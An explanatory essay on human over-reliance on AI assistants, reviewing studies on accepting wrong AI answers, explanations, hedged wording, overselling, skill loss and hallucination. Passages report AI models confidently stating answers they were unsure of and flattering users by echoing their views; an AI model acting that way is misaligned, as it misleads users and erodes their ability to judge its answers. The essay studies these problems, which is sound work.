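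According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who enjoy thinking hard or are good at unfamiliar problems rejected more of the wrong answers. People with greater trust in the technology accepted more of them. In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Payment and feedback improved scores, but wrong advice still lowered them.

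An AI's explanations seem to help people when they make its answer easier to check, and to hurt when they only make it more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations helped with difficult mazes, where checking the explanation took far less effort than solving the maze.

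Two other approaches look promising. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with designs that made people think for themselves, for example by having them answer before they saw the AI's answer. Participants liked those designs least. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right.

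Users can rely on a model's tone only if the model expresses its doubts and those doubts are a good guide to its mistakes. Anthropic found a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A user who relied on its tone would not have known it was unsure.

Better models change the calculation in another way. The share of answers that mislead a user is

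model's error rate × share of errors the user misses

If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its user misses half the errors, 10% of its answers mislead the user. If a later model is wrong 2% of the time and the user, now careless, misses 90% of the errors, the share falls to 1.8%. The user is much better off on average despite having almost stopped checking. But the remaining errors may be the hardest to notice, and someone who has seen 50 good answers in a row has little reason to look closely at the next.

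### Does overselling make this worse?

What people hear about an AI affects how they see it. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to the same mental-health chatbot after describing it to each person as either caring, manipulative or without motives. People who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and more effective. In 2024, Agnes Kloft and colleagues told people that an AI would help them with a simple task, although no AI was involved. Participants expected to do better with the AI's help even when they had been told it was unreliable.

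Neither experiment used real advertising or counted the wrong answers people accepted, so the link between overselling and accepting wrong answers is an inference. Descriptions can raise trust, and Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust accepted more wrong answers, but those people may have differed in other ways. A direct test would randomly assign people different product claims, give them all the same faulty assistant, and count the mistakes they caught. Kloft's result suggests that modest descriptions alone might not help much, because people already have high expectations.

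### Losing practice

The best-known study of how AI affects people's abilities is "Your Brain on ChatGPT", which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT released in June 2025. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18 that wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

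Headlines about "brain rot" went far beyond the study's findings. With 18 people per group, a simple comparison has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, about 0.95 standard deviations or more. The claim about lasting effects rests on a fourth session, in which only 18 participants returned and swapped conditions. Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers in Australia, pointed out that the people who had used ChatGPT were writing without it for the first time, whereas the comparison group had already done so three times. Practice alone could explain the difference. Milan Stankovic and colleagues also criticised the analysis of the brain recordings. Less brain activity isn't harmful in itself, since using a calculator presumably reduces it too. The forgotten quotations are easier to interpret, because people have little reason to remember a sentence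 they didn't compose.

Larger or better controlled studies have tested how people perform after AI help is removed. Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to an AI assistant after about ten minutes did worse than those who had never had it, and they gave up more often. Ten minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so this probably reflects lower effort more than lost skill.

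People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place, as the Turkish students with a plain chatbot did. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%. The group with the assistant finished only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance.

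The best evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from research on a different kind of AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using a system that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. Cheng has a similar worry about LLMs, that people will lose the ability to deal with difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026), but her experiments were too short to test that.

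More accurate models could make this problem worse, because people who step in less often get less practice. Losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it any more, but a doctor or programmer who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes still needs theirs.

### Are these faults inherent in language models?

Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. This is a narrower claim than the one critics often make, that LLMs will always hallucinate because they only predict text. The proof depends on freshly pretrained models being calibrated, as they usually are, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often they are right. A system that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

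That example is barely a language model, so the 2026 results are a better guide to what is practical. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of some very hard questions, but it did not fully answer 37% of them. Developers can't teach a model a fact that is missing from its training data, but they can decide how often it guesses. They may even have made guessing worse. OpenAI's charts from 2023 show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

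Some errors that looked built in turned out to be fixable. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes text as tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Sycophancy comes partly from prediction. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models tended to repeat a user's stated political views even before any training on people's preferences, perhaps because people online often talk to others who agree with them. But Cheng and colleagues made a model either flattering or frank for their experiments, and Anthropic's scores improved from one release to the next. Developers can therefore largely choose how much a model flatters, though reducing flattery could hurt their business if customers prefer it.

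Product design matters most for bad citations, over-trust and loss of practice. A company can check that a linked article supports an answer, show which claims are uncertain, or ask users for their own answer first. Even so, people over-rely on many kinds of machine, and the system in the Polish hospitals produced no text. LLMs add fluent prose on almost any subject, and it sounds much the same whether it is right or wrong.

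Loss of practice is the hardest of these problems to fix because the only sure remedy is to work without the tool some of the time. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI to maintain its doctors' skills, but the doctors would then miss some growths that the AI would have caught.
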